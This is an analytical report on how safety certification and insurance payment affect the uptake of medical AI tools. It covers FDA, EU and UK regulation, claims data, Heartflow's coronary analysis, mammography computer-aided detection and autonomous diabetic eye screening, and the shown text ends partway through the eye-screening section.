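# Does safety certification speed or slow the uptake of AI tools?

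## How certification could raise or lower use

Safety certification is the official permission or conformity mark that a product needs before its maker may sell it. Medical devices have needed it for decades. In the United States and Europe, this requirement also covers AI software used to look for strokes on brain scans or disease in the retina. Many other AI tools reach doctors and patients without a certificate, because the rules do not cover them or nobody enforces the rules.

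Regulators usually defend certification on grounds of safety, but its effect on uptake, meaning actual use, is disputed. Supporters argue that doctors and patients won't use tools they don't trust, and that certification builds trust. Makers complain that the cost and delay of certification keep good tools from patients. Both can be right, but about different tools. Medicine has the best data on this, so the rules for medical devices are the place to start.

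### The routes to market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a maker must prove. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the main routes to market. For 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but whose risks can be managed with the ordinary controls. Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to Class III devices, such as those that sustain life, and requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. The term "FDA authorisation" covers all three routes.

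Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, counted 96% of listed AI devices as 510(k) clearances, 3% as De Novo and 1% as premarket approvals. This limits what a buyer can infer from a certificate, because only some 510(k) submissions have to include clinical evidence. A tool can be cleared as comparable to an older one without anyone having shown that patients do better with it.

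In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), based on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to assess devices. Makers of most Class I devices self-certify, which means they declare conformity without an outside check before sale. Medical software rarely qualifies for self-certification because the EU's current rule for software, Rule 11, leaves virtually none in Class I, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

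The European Commission proposed a looser version of the rule in December 2025, but lawyers disagree about how much it would change. Crowell & Moring expect lower classes for some software and less work for notified bodies. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in Class IIa or above. The stricter rule still applies for now, since the European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

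In Great Britain, makers must register every device with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), before sale, and the device must carry either the British UKCA mark or a CE mark, according to the MHRA's *Regulating medical devices in the UK*. Most makers of Class I devices can self-certify. British law still follows older EU directives, so a program that its maker can self-certify in Britain will often need certification from a notified body in the EU. About 90% of devices registered in Britain rely on the CE mark, according to UK slides from IMDRF (2026), a forum of device regulators. In October 2026 the government announced that it would recognise CE marks indefinitely, which effectively shelves a plan to require a separate British mark by 2030 (Law, 2026, *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*).

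### When software counts as a device

A program needs none of this unless it is legally a medical device. That depends mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker claims for it in labels, instructions and advertising. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the EU guidance, notes that whether software qualifies depends almost entirely on this claim and not on how the software works. Two products built on the same language model can therefore have different legal status.

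The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes two products whose regulatory status could change with new features. TORTUS is an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its maker has self-declared it as a Class I medical device, and it would probably move to a higher class if it began to support diagnosis. Numan treats its health coach chatbot, Nu, as a wellness product and not as a medical device. The company was planning to have Nu explain users' own blood test results, and the workshop's participants thought this could make it a medical device.

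Participants also thought wording mattered. In their view, a chatbot that outputs "You may have this disease" leaves the decision with the user, while "You have this disease" looks like the output of a device. They gave little weight to disclaimers and felt that a product's status should depend on what it does. That test would cover many more chatbots than one based on the maker's claims.

American law draws the line elsewhere. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets that exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives the rule of thumb that other software is probably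 excluded if it works from ordinary clinical information, offers a clinician options, and makes its reasoning clear enough to check.

An exempt tool is one that needs no certificate because it falls outside the device rules. The FDA also uses "exempt" for low-risk devices, such as elastic bandages, that need no 510(k). Those are still devices, and most must follow general rules on manufacture and labelling. A non-compliant tool is one that people use without a certificate the rules require, such as a stroke detector that a company sells to American hospitals without FDA authorisation.

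Grouping exempt and non-compliant tools together as "uncertified AI" muddles the evidence. If an exempt tool spreads quickly, buyers want it and no certification requirement held it back. Buyers of a fast-spreading non-compliant tool did not care about the missing certificate, did not know about it, or did not expect anyone to enforce the rule. Enforcement may well be weak. ABHI, a British trade body for device makers, describes it as especially hard to see among self-declared Class I products.

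Some tools fall between regulated and exempt. Since January 2026, the FDA has said it intends to use "enforcement discretion" for certain software that recommends a single option where only one is clinically appropriate (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The agency does not plan to enforce the device requirements against such software, but it has not declared the software exempt.

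### Why a certificate might raise use

First, certification could affect use by giving buyers and users information. Hospital managers and most doctors can't easily tell a good algorithm from a bad one, and Lenz heard clinicians at a conference say that they often struggled to find performance data on AI devices. A certificate can help them judge a tool if they trust the process behind it, but in Britain many apparently don't. When the MHRA's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare sought views, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A certificate from a system that people consider too weak may do little to persuade them to use a tool.

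Certification can raise use directly by making a tool legal to sell. If a tool is a medical device, its maker can't lawfully sell it without a certificate, and a cautious hospital won't buy it without one.

Insurers and hospital purchasing departments can require a certificate before they consider a product, but certification evidently does not guarantee payment. Zhou and Gattinger (2024), in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, call financing the gatekeeper to clinical adoption. In the United States, payment runs largely through CPT codes, the billing codes for medical services. They found only 16 codes for AI procedures at a time when the FDA had authorised hundreds of AI devices.

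A certificate may also protect people from blame. A doctor who makes a mistake by following a certified tool can cite the certificate, and so can the hospital that bought the tool. It is unclear how much this would help in court. Zhou and Gattinger describe liability for medical AI as still in flux, and the National Commission wanted contracts to divide responsibility more clearly so that frontline staff do not bear all of it once a tool is in use.

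### Why it might lower use

Certification costs money, and makers pass on what they can to buyers. The FDA charges a fee for many applications, though small businesses can get a substantial reduction. Makers also have to pay for the tests and paperwork that the application requires. In the EU, notified bodies' certificates last at most five years, so some of the expense recurs.

Delays from certification can matter as much as its cost. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*, reports that an evaluation of the EU rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. This finding carries some weight because the evaluation informed the European Commission's own proposal, whereas most complaints about device rules come from makers and their lawyers, who have an obvious interest. Britain may try to shorten the delay. The MHRA's *Independent Commission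 led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, in which hospitals would use a new model under close supervision before it received fuller permission. The government accepted this and the National Commission's other recommendations in October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

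A certificate also covers only the intended purpose, which can make a product less useful. Participants in the MHRA's workshop wanted makers to build in technical limits that stop people from using a device beyond its tested function. They also noted that users may lose interest in a restricted product and turn to a general-purpose chatbot with no such limits. Certification would then lower the use of certified tools without reducing the use of AI for medical questions.

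Updates are a particular problem for AI because developers improve models all the time, and a substantial change to a device can trigger a fresh assessment. ABHI complains that makers can't predict which changes they must report or have reassessed, and the National Commission agreed that the current British framework does not make timely updating easy. A maker may sensibly leave an older model in place. Numan faced a similar choice about blood tests, because the more useful feature would bring in the regulator.

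Finally, some makers never apply for certification, and others leave the market. Morgan Lewis's *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) mentions concern about devices withdrawn from the EU market. This effect is hard to see in usage figures, because nobody records the patients who went without a tool that was never launched. Economists have instead compared the number of new devices before and after a change in the rules.

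### A worked example

A small model helps to show when each side of the argument should win. Suppose that a buyer believes a tool works with probability *p*. If it works, the buyer gains a benefit *B*. If it fails, the buyer suffers a harm *H*. Buying and running it costs *c*. The buyer adopts the tool if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c* > 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* = 100, *H* = 200, *c* = 10 and the buyer starts with *p* = 0.6. The expected benefit is 60, the expected harm is 80 and the cost is 10, so the net value is −30 and the buyer declines. If a certificate raises *p* to 0.8, the net value becomes 80 − 40 − 10 = +30 and the buyer adopts. If the certificate also adds 35 to the price, the net value falls to −5 and the buyer declines again.

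For a tool that can do little damage, say *H* = 20, the same certificate has a different effect.

| Tool | Belief *p* | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High harm (*H* = 200), no certificate | 0.6 | 10 | −30 |
| High harm, free certificate | 0.8 | 10 | +30 |
| High harm, certificate adds 35 | 0.8 | 45 | −5 |
| Low harm (*H* = 20), no certificate | 0.6 | 10 | +42 |
| Low harm, certificate adds 35 | 0.8 | 45 | +31 |

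The buyer of the low-harm tool would have adopted it without the certificate, which makes that buyer more confident but worse off. In general, a rise in belief is worth the size of the rise times (*B* + *H*), so the same rise is worth more when mistakes do more harm. A rise of 0.2 is worth 0.2 × 300 = 60 for the dangerous tool, but only 0.2 × 120 = 24 for the low-harm one.

This buyer still adopts the low-harm tool at +31, so a compulsory certificate would not reduce use here. But it would deter a less keen buyer, such as one with *B* = 50, for whom the tool is worth +12 uncertified and −9 certified.

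A certificate should raise a buyer's *p* only if good tools pass the assessment more often than bad ones do. Suppose 80% of good tools pass and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 tools, 60 of them good, 48 good tools and 12 bad ones would be certified, so *p* would rise from 0.6 to 48/60, or 0.8. If nearly every applicant passes, *p* should barely change. This is the worry about self-certification, where a buyer has only the maker's own declaration to rely on before sale.

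If an insurer pays 10 for a certified tool and nothing for an uncertified one, the value of the high-harm tool rises from −5 to +5, and the buyer adopts it. The certified low-harm tool rises to +41, but the uncertified version is worth +42, so a buyer who is free to choose would skip certification unless the payment exceeded 11. A rise in use after certification does not prove a rise in trust, because payment can also persuade a buyer who learns nothing from the certificate. If *p* stays at 0.6 and certification adds no cost, any payment above 30 is enough for that buyer to adopt the high-harm tool.

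Protection from blame would lower *H*, the harm that falls on the buyer. If a certificate cut *H* from 200 to 120 and left belief unchanged, the result would be +2, even though the patient would be no safer.

The model omits delay, though each year of waiting is a year with no use. It also omits narrower permitted use, which would reduce *B*, and slower updates, which could reduce both *B* and *p*. In the model, a single buyer chooses the tool, pays for it, uses it and takes the blame, but in a hospital those are usually different people.

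### From authorised to used

Before an AI tool affects a patient, a regulator authorises it or its maker declares conformity, a hospital buys it, technical staff install it and connect it to other systems, and clinicians choose whether to use it. Certification acts most directly on the first of these stages. A doctor's view of the tool may depend more on whether it slows down the clinic than on whether it is certified.

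Zhou and Gattinger cite the example of Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease. Developers had trained it on high-quality images, but in clinics, dirty lenses, poor lighting and inexperienced operators produced worse images, and performance fell. The software also changed how clinics worked, and staff and patients had to adjust. A certificate based on high-quality test images would not have fixed these problems.

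Certification can increase purchases of a tool without increasing its use if hospitals lack the staff to install it. Suppose that 40 of 100 similar hospitals buy a tool, but there are enough technical staff to install it in only 30. If clinicians in those 30 use it for half of their eligible patients, it reaches 15% of eligible patients overall. If certification raises the number of buyers to 60 but no one hires more technical staff, it still reaches 15%. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a British charity that did research for the National Commission, made a similar point, saying that the real test would be the health service's capacity to implement and monitor AI.

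Evidence about one stage can therefore mislead about another. Authorisation lists show how many products are authorised, and contracts show what has been purchased. Insurance claims are a closer measure of use, but they miss any use that nobody bills for.

### Why comparing certified with uncertified tools is not enough

Comparing how much people use certified and uncertified tools is a poor test of certification's effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Tools exempt from certification tend to carry less risk, which is a large part of why they are exempt. They are also often cheaper, and many run in a web browser, while a scan-reading program has to connect to a hospital's imaging system.

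In the worked example, certification moves the high-harm tool from −30 to −5, even with the added cost, but that is not enough for it to sell. The uncertified low-harm tool, at +42, does sell, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that certification reduced demand.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Makers are more likely to pay for certification when they expect strong sales, and a company that can afford it can probably also afford a sales team and good technical support. Its product might have done well without certification.

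Better comparisons hold more things constant. Researchers can compare certified and uncertified tools that do the same job, or follow one tool from before its certificate to after. They can also run an experiment that shows people identical descriptions of a tool and varies only the label. This isolates the label's effect on trust, but it measures what people say they would do rather than what they do at work. Following a single tool gets closer to real use, but payment, marketing and a new software version may all arrive at about the same time as the certificate.

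## Use of FDA-authorised AI devices in US insurance claims

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, and people often cite its length as a sign that AI is spreading through medicine. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). About 60% of the entries date from 2023 or later. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries and cardiovascular medicine for 154. Mesko found no device that runs on generative AI.

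Authorisation only permits a maker to sell a device, and the FDA's list is a rough guide to which devices are authorised. Entries are listed by submission number, so a maker may appear several times with new versions of one product. The FDA compiles the list from public information and has said that it is not exhaustive.

### Finding AI in billing records

Insurance claims come closer to showing use because they list services by the CPT codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. If a code covers only an AI procedure, each claim with that code records a use of the AI, or at least a charge for it.

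Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, looked for all such codes. They searched for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and similar terms, first in the AMA's Category III codes, which are temporary codes for new technologies, and then in the other codes. Code descriptions rarely name a product, so they also read insurers' policy documents, which often do. They counted a code as AI if the maker advertised its product as AI or if someone else, such as an insurer or a news outlet, described it that way. They excluded codes that doctors also use to bill for devices without AI, codes created before 2016, and codes for laboratories' proprietary tests.

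That left 32 codes for 16 procedures. Wu and colleagues looked for these codes in 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023, in a database that mostly covers privately insured people under 65. They estimate that the database holds about 40% of all US claims.

The 16 AI procedures accounted for about 91,500 claims, or roughly eight in every million. Analysis of coronary artery disease made up nearly three quarters of these, and screening for diabetic eye disease brought the share to 90%. Only four procedures had more than 1,000 claims. Six had four or fewer, including two with none.

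The table shows the four leaders. The authorisation dates come from Wu and colleagues, except for Heartflow's, which they give wrongly as 2019.

| Procedure | Example product | First FDA authorisation | Billing code from | Claims to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Heartflow | November 2014 | 2018 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic eye disease | LumineticsCore | January 2018 | January 2021 | 15,097 |
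| Coronary plaque | Cleerly | October 2019 | January 2021 | 4,459 |
| Liver MRI | LiverMultiScan | September 2017 | January 2021 | 2,428 |

The totals were low partly because the codes were new. Fifteen of the 16 procedures had received their codes since 2021, and the median procedure had been billable for only about a year. Claims for the most frequently billed procedures were also growing quickly.

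All four products received their own billing code more than a year after FDA authorisation, and three of them received it about three years or more after. People who complain about regulatory delay tend to overlook this gap. During it, the devices were legal to sell, but hospitals had no dedicated code to bill for them, so claims data can't show how much hospitals used them.

The eye screening had more than three times as many claims as the plaque analysis, even though Anthem, a private insurer, paid a median of $127.81 for the screening and $692.91 for the plaque analysis. Both codes took effect in January 2021. Certainty of payment may have mattered more than the amount, since the eye screening had a permanent code with a national Medicare price, while the plaque analysis had only temporary codes.

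Use also varied widely by place. Wu and colleagues found AI claims in about one in ten of the 22,704 zip codes with at least one medical institution. The share was 71% for zip codes with an academic hospital and 9% for the rest. It was 14% in metropolitan areas and 3% elsewhere, and 18% in zip codes with a median household income above $100,000 and 9% in poorer ones.

The paper describes zip codes with an academic hospital as 17 times more likely to have AI use, but this figure is an odds ratio. The percentage of zip codes with AI use was about eight times as high among those with an academic hospital as among those without one. Even that probably exaggerates the difference, because a single claim was enough to count a zip code as having AI use, and places with a teaching hospital file far more claims of every kind.

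FDA authorisation can't explain these gaps, because it applies equally to rural clinics and university hospitals across the country. Differences in money, equipment and technical staff are more likely explanations.

### Medicare patients and more recent claims

Most Americans over 65 have Medicare, the federal insurance programme, so these data include few of them. Manatt, an American law firm, analysed Medicare's own records in an article published on Mondaq. It found that the number of members who received care under an AI code rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, an increase of nearly 4,000%. The 2023 figure was still only about 0.16% of Medicare's roughly 66 million members.

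Almost 40,000 of the Medicare members counted in 2023 had a claim for an AI reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG), under a code that took effect only that January. Without them, the total falls to about 65,000, or one member in 1,000. Manatt suspects that a Mayo Clinic study explains the ECG claims. The state figures support this, since Minnesota, where Mayo has its headquarters, had nearly 13,000 recipients per million members, while Vermont had 136. But Manatt also describes the study as retrospective, and it is unclear why an analysis of old ECGs would generate new bills.

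Growth has continued since then. *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026), a study for Serif Health, which sells medical price data, tracked 21 AI procedures in a national sample of claims. The number of patients rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. Some of the rise may come from codes that the AMA added during that period.

Pajerowski also compared the number of providers who bill for these procedures with the number who could. By late 2025, about 1,000 providers a month in the sample were billing for at least one of the procedures, while more than 200,000 provider organisations had agreed prices with insurers for these codes. The comparison is rough, since the smaller number comes from only a sample of claims, and many of the organisations with an agreed price probably have no reason to scan a heart or a liver. Even so, the gap is too wide for a lack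 of insurance coverage to be the main reason most of them don't bill for these procedures.

### Heartflow

Heartflow, a Californian company, makes the best-known product in the group of AI procedures billed most heavily for both privately insured and Medicare patients. A CT scan can show that a coronary artery is narrow, but it does not directly show how much the narrowing restricts blood flow. To find out, cardiologists traditionally thread a catheter into the artery and measure the drop in pressure across the narrowing, which gives a figure called fractional flow reserve (FFR). Heartflow's software estimates FFR from the scan by building a 3D model of the patient's arteries and calculating how blood would flow through them.

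Published accounts disagree about when the FDA first authorised Heartflow's device. RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN130045*, a copy of the FDA's record, shows that the agency received the application in November 2013 and granted De Novo authorisation on 26 November 2014. NEJM's *FDA Approves New Noninvasive FFR Technology* (2014) reported the decision two days later. Heartflow therefore had authorisation more than three years before Medicare began to pay for the device in 2018. Wu and colleagues mistakenly give 2019, which would put authorisation after the billing code and imply that insurers had paid for an unauthorised device.

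*Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2024) uses every claim from traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. Claims for the analysis rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022, and the number of hospitals billing for it rose from 66 to 323. There is no count of its use before the code existed, but only 66 hospitals billed for it in the first year of payment, so use was probably small in the three years before that.

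Medicare also became easier to bill. In November 2021 it set a national rate of $930.34 for an analysis ordered in a doctor's office, according to Wu and colleagues. In 2022 it began paying physicians as well as hospital outpatient departments.

Even with payment, few eligible patients got the analysis. Zink and colleagues found that only 2.2% of patients who had a diagnostic CT scan of the coronary arteries also had Heartflow's analysis. The company's finance chief says roughly a third of scans qualify for it (Wallace, 2026, *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). If that also holds for Medicare patients, the software was used for about one in 15 eligible patients.

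Part of the reason is equipment. The software analyses a CT scan, and only about 43% of the hospitals that Zink and colleagues studied billed for that scan. Of those, 17% also billed for Heartflow's analysis. These hospitals had 438 beds on average, compared with 241 at hospitals that billed only for the scan, and were more likely to belong to a larger health system. Many of them rarely used the software. The median hospital submitted 30 claims over five years, and the busiest fifth submitted two thirds of all claims.

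FDA authorisation made Heartflow's product eligible for insurance payment. UnitedHealthcare's *Non-Invasive Fractional Flow Reserve (FFR) for Ischemic Heart Disease*, a policy for the insurer's privately run Medicare plans, covers "FDA-approved FFR-ct technology" for patients who meet its clinical criteria. That wording would exclude a rival product without FDA authorisation, however good it was. This is the clearest evidence in the Heartflow case that certification can increase use, and the effect comes through payment, whatever doctors think of the certificate.

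Several other things helped Heartflow. Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow reports significant revenue growth as CCTA sees wider adoption* links the company's success to its inclusion in American cardiologists' 2021 guidelines on chest pain. Heartflow also spends heavily on selling. It reported sales and administrative costs of $44.8 million for April to June 2026, about 70% of its revenue, and had accumulated losses of more than $1.1 billion (Heartflow, 2026). Most makers of AI devices could not afford to lose that much while waiting for hospitals to adopt their products.

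Wallace reports 98,155 paid Heartflow analyses in the third quarter of 2026, up 89.5% from a year earlier. Much of the increase seems to come from a newer product that measures plaque, because the company's forecast implied growth of only about 37% for the original FFR analysis in the following quarter. Heartflow expected about 1,300 customers to have the plaque product by the end of 2026, up from close to 500 at the start of the year. New customers generally take about a year to reach near-full use of the FFR analysis, so use lags behind sales even for a product that insurers pay for.

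It is hard to say how much each factor contributed to Heartflow's uptake. Authorisation, payment, guidelines and marketing arrived over a dozen years, and no similar company had all but one of them for comparison. Zink and colleagues say they can't tell how Medicare payment affected use. But the order of events suggests that authorisation alone achieved little.

### What claims leave out

Heartflow appears in claims because it has its own billing code. The AMA could give it one because it sells a measurement that doctors can't get by looking at the scan. Most radiology AI helps with work that insurers already pay for, such as reading a scan for signs of disease, so the hospital bills for the scan under the same code whether or not it uses AI. A hospital could run an algorithm on every chest X-ray without this appearing in its claims. Radiology makes up 76% of the FDA's list, so the largest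 group of devices is also the one whose use is hardest to measure from claims.

Wu and colleagues give several examples of use that they could not count. One mammography code covers both modern AI and the older software that hospitals have used since the 1990s. Medicare pays for Viz.ai's stroke detector through a separate scheme for new hospital technology. GE builds some of its AI into X-ray machines and does not sell it separately, so there is no separate bill. Hospitals often don't bill for tools used in pilot studies.

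Actual AI use is therefore higher than the claims show, perhaps much higher. For an individual procedure, though, claims can overstate use. A hospital may charge for an analysis that the doctor never looks at, and the burst of ECG claims in 2023 may not reflect routine care.

These omissions also bias explanations of why doctors use AI. Payment looks essential in claims data partly because the data leave out unpaid use. To measure the effect of payment properly, researchers would need to know how often hospitals use authorised tools that have no billing code, which claims don't show.

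Surveys can find some of this hidden use by asking doctors directly, but many of their questions are about attitudes. Pajerowski cites the AMA's 2026 survey, in which more than 75% of physicians said that AI tools can improve their ability to care for patients, while 40% felt both excited and concerned. These opinions are about clinical AI in general, and a doctor who thinks well of AI may work in a hospital that has not bought any, so they don't show how many radiologists use an authorised device. They do make it less likely that blanket distrust of AI explains the low numbers in the claims.

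### What authorisation tells a buyer

A device on the FDA's list is legal to sell, and a hospital manager can read the FDA's public summary of the evidence for more detail. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read these summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023, in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

The summaries often omitted basic facts that a buyer would want. Nearly half did not state what kind of study the maker had done, and only six described a randomised trial. Just 24% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches. Three reported outcomes for patients, such as survival. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but unpublished evidence does not help a hospital choose between two products.

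Comparing a device with an older one doesn't fill the gap. Lin and colleagues note that a third of AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from devices that did not use AI. The older device may also have had little clinical testing.

Buyers may think the certificate means more than it does. Wu and colleagues wrote that FDA approval "always requires a full clinical trial", which is untrue of most AI devices. If specialists can make this mistake in a leading journal, some hospital managers probably make it too. They would then have more confidence in certified devices, and perhaps buy more of them, than the evidence justifies.

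Lunde (2026) searched a trial register and the medical literature for evidence on 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, beyond what the FDA's summaries contain. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Lunde's count of three devices tested on patient outcomes is probably too low. He found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, or 0.9%, whereas Lin and colleagues found them for 272 of their 691, or 39%. The two must have counted differently, and Lunde may have included only papers that he could link to a registered trial. Heartflow alone claims more than 625 publications. But even if the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes were ten times Lunde's, it would be only about 2% of the total.

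Better evidence can take years to arrive. In August 2026, almost 12 years after the FDA granted the software De Novo authorisation, *Late Breaking Data from Independent Government-Funded Trial at ESC* (Heartflow, 2026) announced that Heartflow's analysis had cut unnecessary invasive heart procedures by nearly half. Hospitals that bought the software early did so without this result, and waiting for it would have meant going without the tool for more than a decade.

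Authorisation might still reassure buyers about safety. Lin and colleagues found reports of adverse events for only 36 of the 691 devices. The events were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Makers had recalled 40 devices, mostly because of software faults. These numbers can't be turned into a rate of harm without data on how often people used each device, which makers rarely publish. A device may have no reported injuries because hardly anyone uses it.

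## Two authorised and paid-for screening tools: mammography and diabetic eye disease

Hospitals seem to have made little use of Heartflow's software until Medicare paid for it, which suggests that a tool needs payment as well as authorisation. Two American screening tools had both FDA authorisation and a Medicare fee, but only one became widely used. Radiologists came to use the first, which looks for breast cancer, on most screening mammograms, although large studies found that it made them no more accurate. The second, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, has done well in trials. But in a study of records from 62 American healthcare organisations, fewer than one diabetic patient in a thousand had been screened with it after three years of payment.

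### Computer-aided detection for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA gave the first product premarket approval, its strictest form of authorisation, in 1998. The supporting studies used test sets of mammograms that researchers had selected in advance. They showed that the software could mark cancers, but not that radiologists would find more of them in routine practice.

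Authorisation alone led to little use of computer-aided detection (CAD). About 10% of American mammography centres had CAD within three years of its authorisation, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that CAD was used in less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001.

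CAD makers thought Medicare coverage was critical to early sales and lobbied Congress for it, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Congress required Medicare to cover CAD in 2000, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2003 it paid $19.13 for each mammogram that a clinic ran through the software.

Use then rose quickly. The table combines three analyses of Medicare data. The first and last figures come from the ASCO Post, the 2003 figure from Health Imaging, and the 2004 and 2008 figures from *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010).

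| Date | Medicare screening mammograms with CAD |
|---|---|
| January 2001 | 3.5% |
| 2003 | 26.9% |
| 2004 | 39% |
| 2008 | 74% |
| December 2009 | 79.7% |

While payment was changing, clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography, which makes CAD easier to run. This switch can't explain much of the early growth in CAD use. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, only 5% of screening mammograms in 2003 were digital and had CAD, at a time when 27% of Medicare's screening mammograms had CAD. The two groups of women differ, but most early CAD use was probably on film.

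In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large test of CAD in ordinary practice. They studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 centres in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres began using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare those centres' results before and after.

With CAD, those centres recalled 32% more women for further tests and did 20% more biopsies, according to NIH. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that rise could easily be chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman whose cancer was found through CAD, 156 women had a needless recall and 14 had a needless biopsy.

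Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four fifths of them read with CAD. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The earlier results could reasonably be questioned because many of the mammograms were on film and radiologists were still learning to use the software. This study used only digital mammograms, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the findings.

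With CAD, radiologists found 1.2 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it. The extra detections may have helped little, since some of these early growths never become dangerous.

In the most worrying result, 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup, but they also cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. Radiologists who rely on the marks may look less carefully at the rest of the image.

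Neither study was a randomised trial, and some researchers reached the opposite conclusion. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 comparison by Gromet's group in which radiologists caught more cancers with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. That result looks like the exception, since a 2008 review of ten studies found that CAD increased recalls without significantly increasing cancer detection.

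CAD kept spreading despite bad results. Five years after Fenton's study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 83% of screening mammograms in Lehman's registries were digital with CAD. By 2015 Medicare's payment had fallen to about $7 an exam, but many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total cost at over $400 million a year. A commentary that was published alongside their paper and appeared in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* called for Medicare to stop paying. In 2017, new billing codes ended the separate fee by making CAD part of the mammogram.

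Newer AI has done much better. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

### An eye exam without an eye doctor

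Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It often causes no symptoms until late, so doctors recommend regular eye exams. Only about 60% of Americans with diabetes have one each year, according to *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge* (KFF Health News, April 2024). To have one, most of the others would need to make a separate appointment with an eye specialist, travel to it and have their pupils dilated.

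IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, moves the exam to the primary care clinic. A staff member with a few hours' training photographs both retinas, and within minutes the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. No doctor reads the images, which is why the FDA calls the system autonomous. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

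The evidence behind the De Novo authorisation of April 2018 was better than that for most devices on the FDA's list. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes a study of 900 primary care patients, with targets the developers had set in advance. The system caught 87.2% of cases, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients, against a target of 82.5%.

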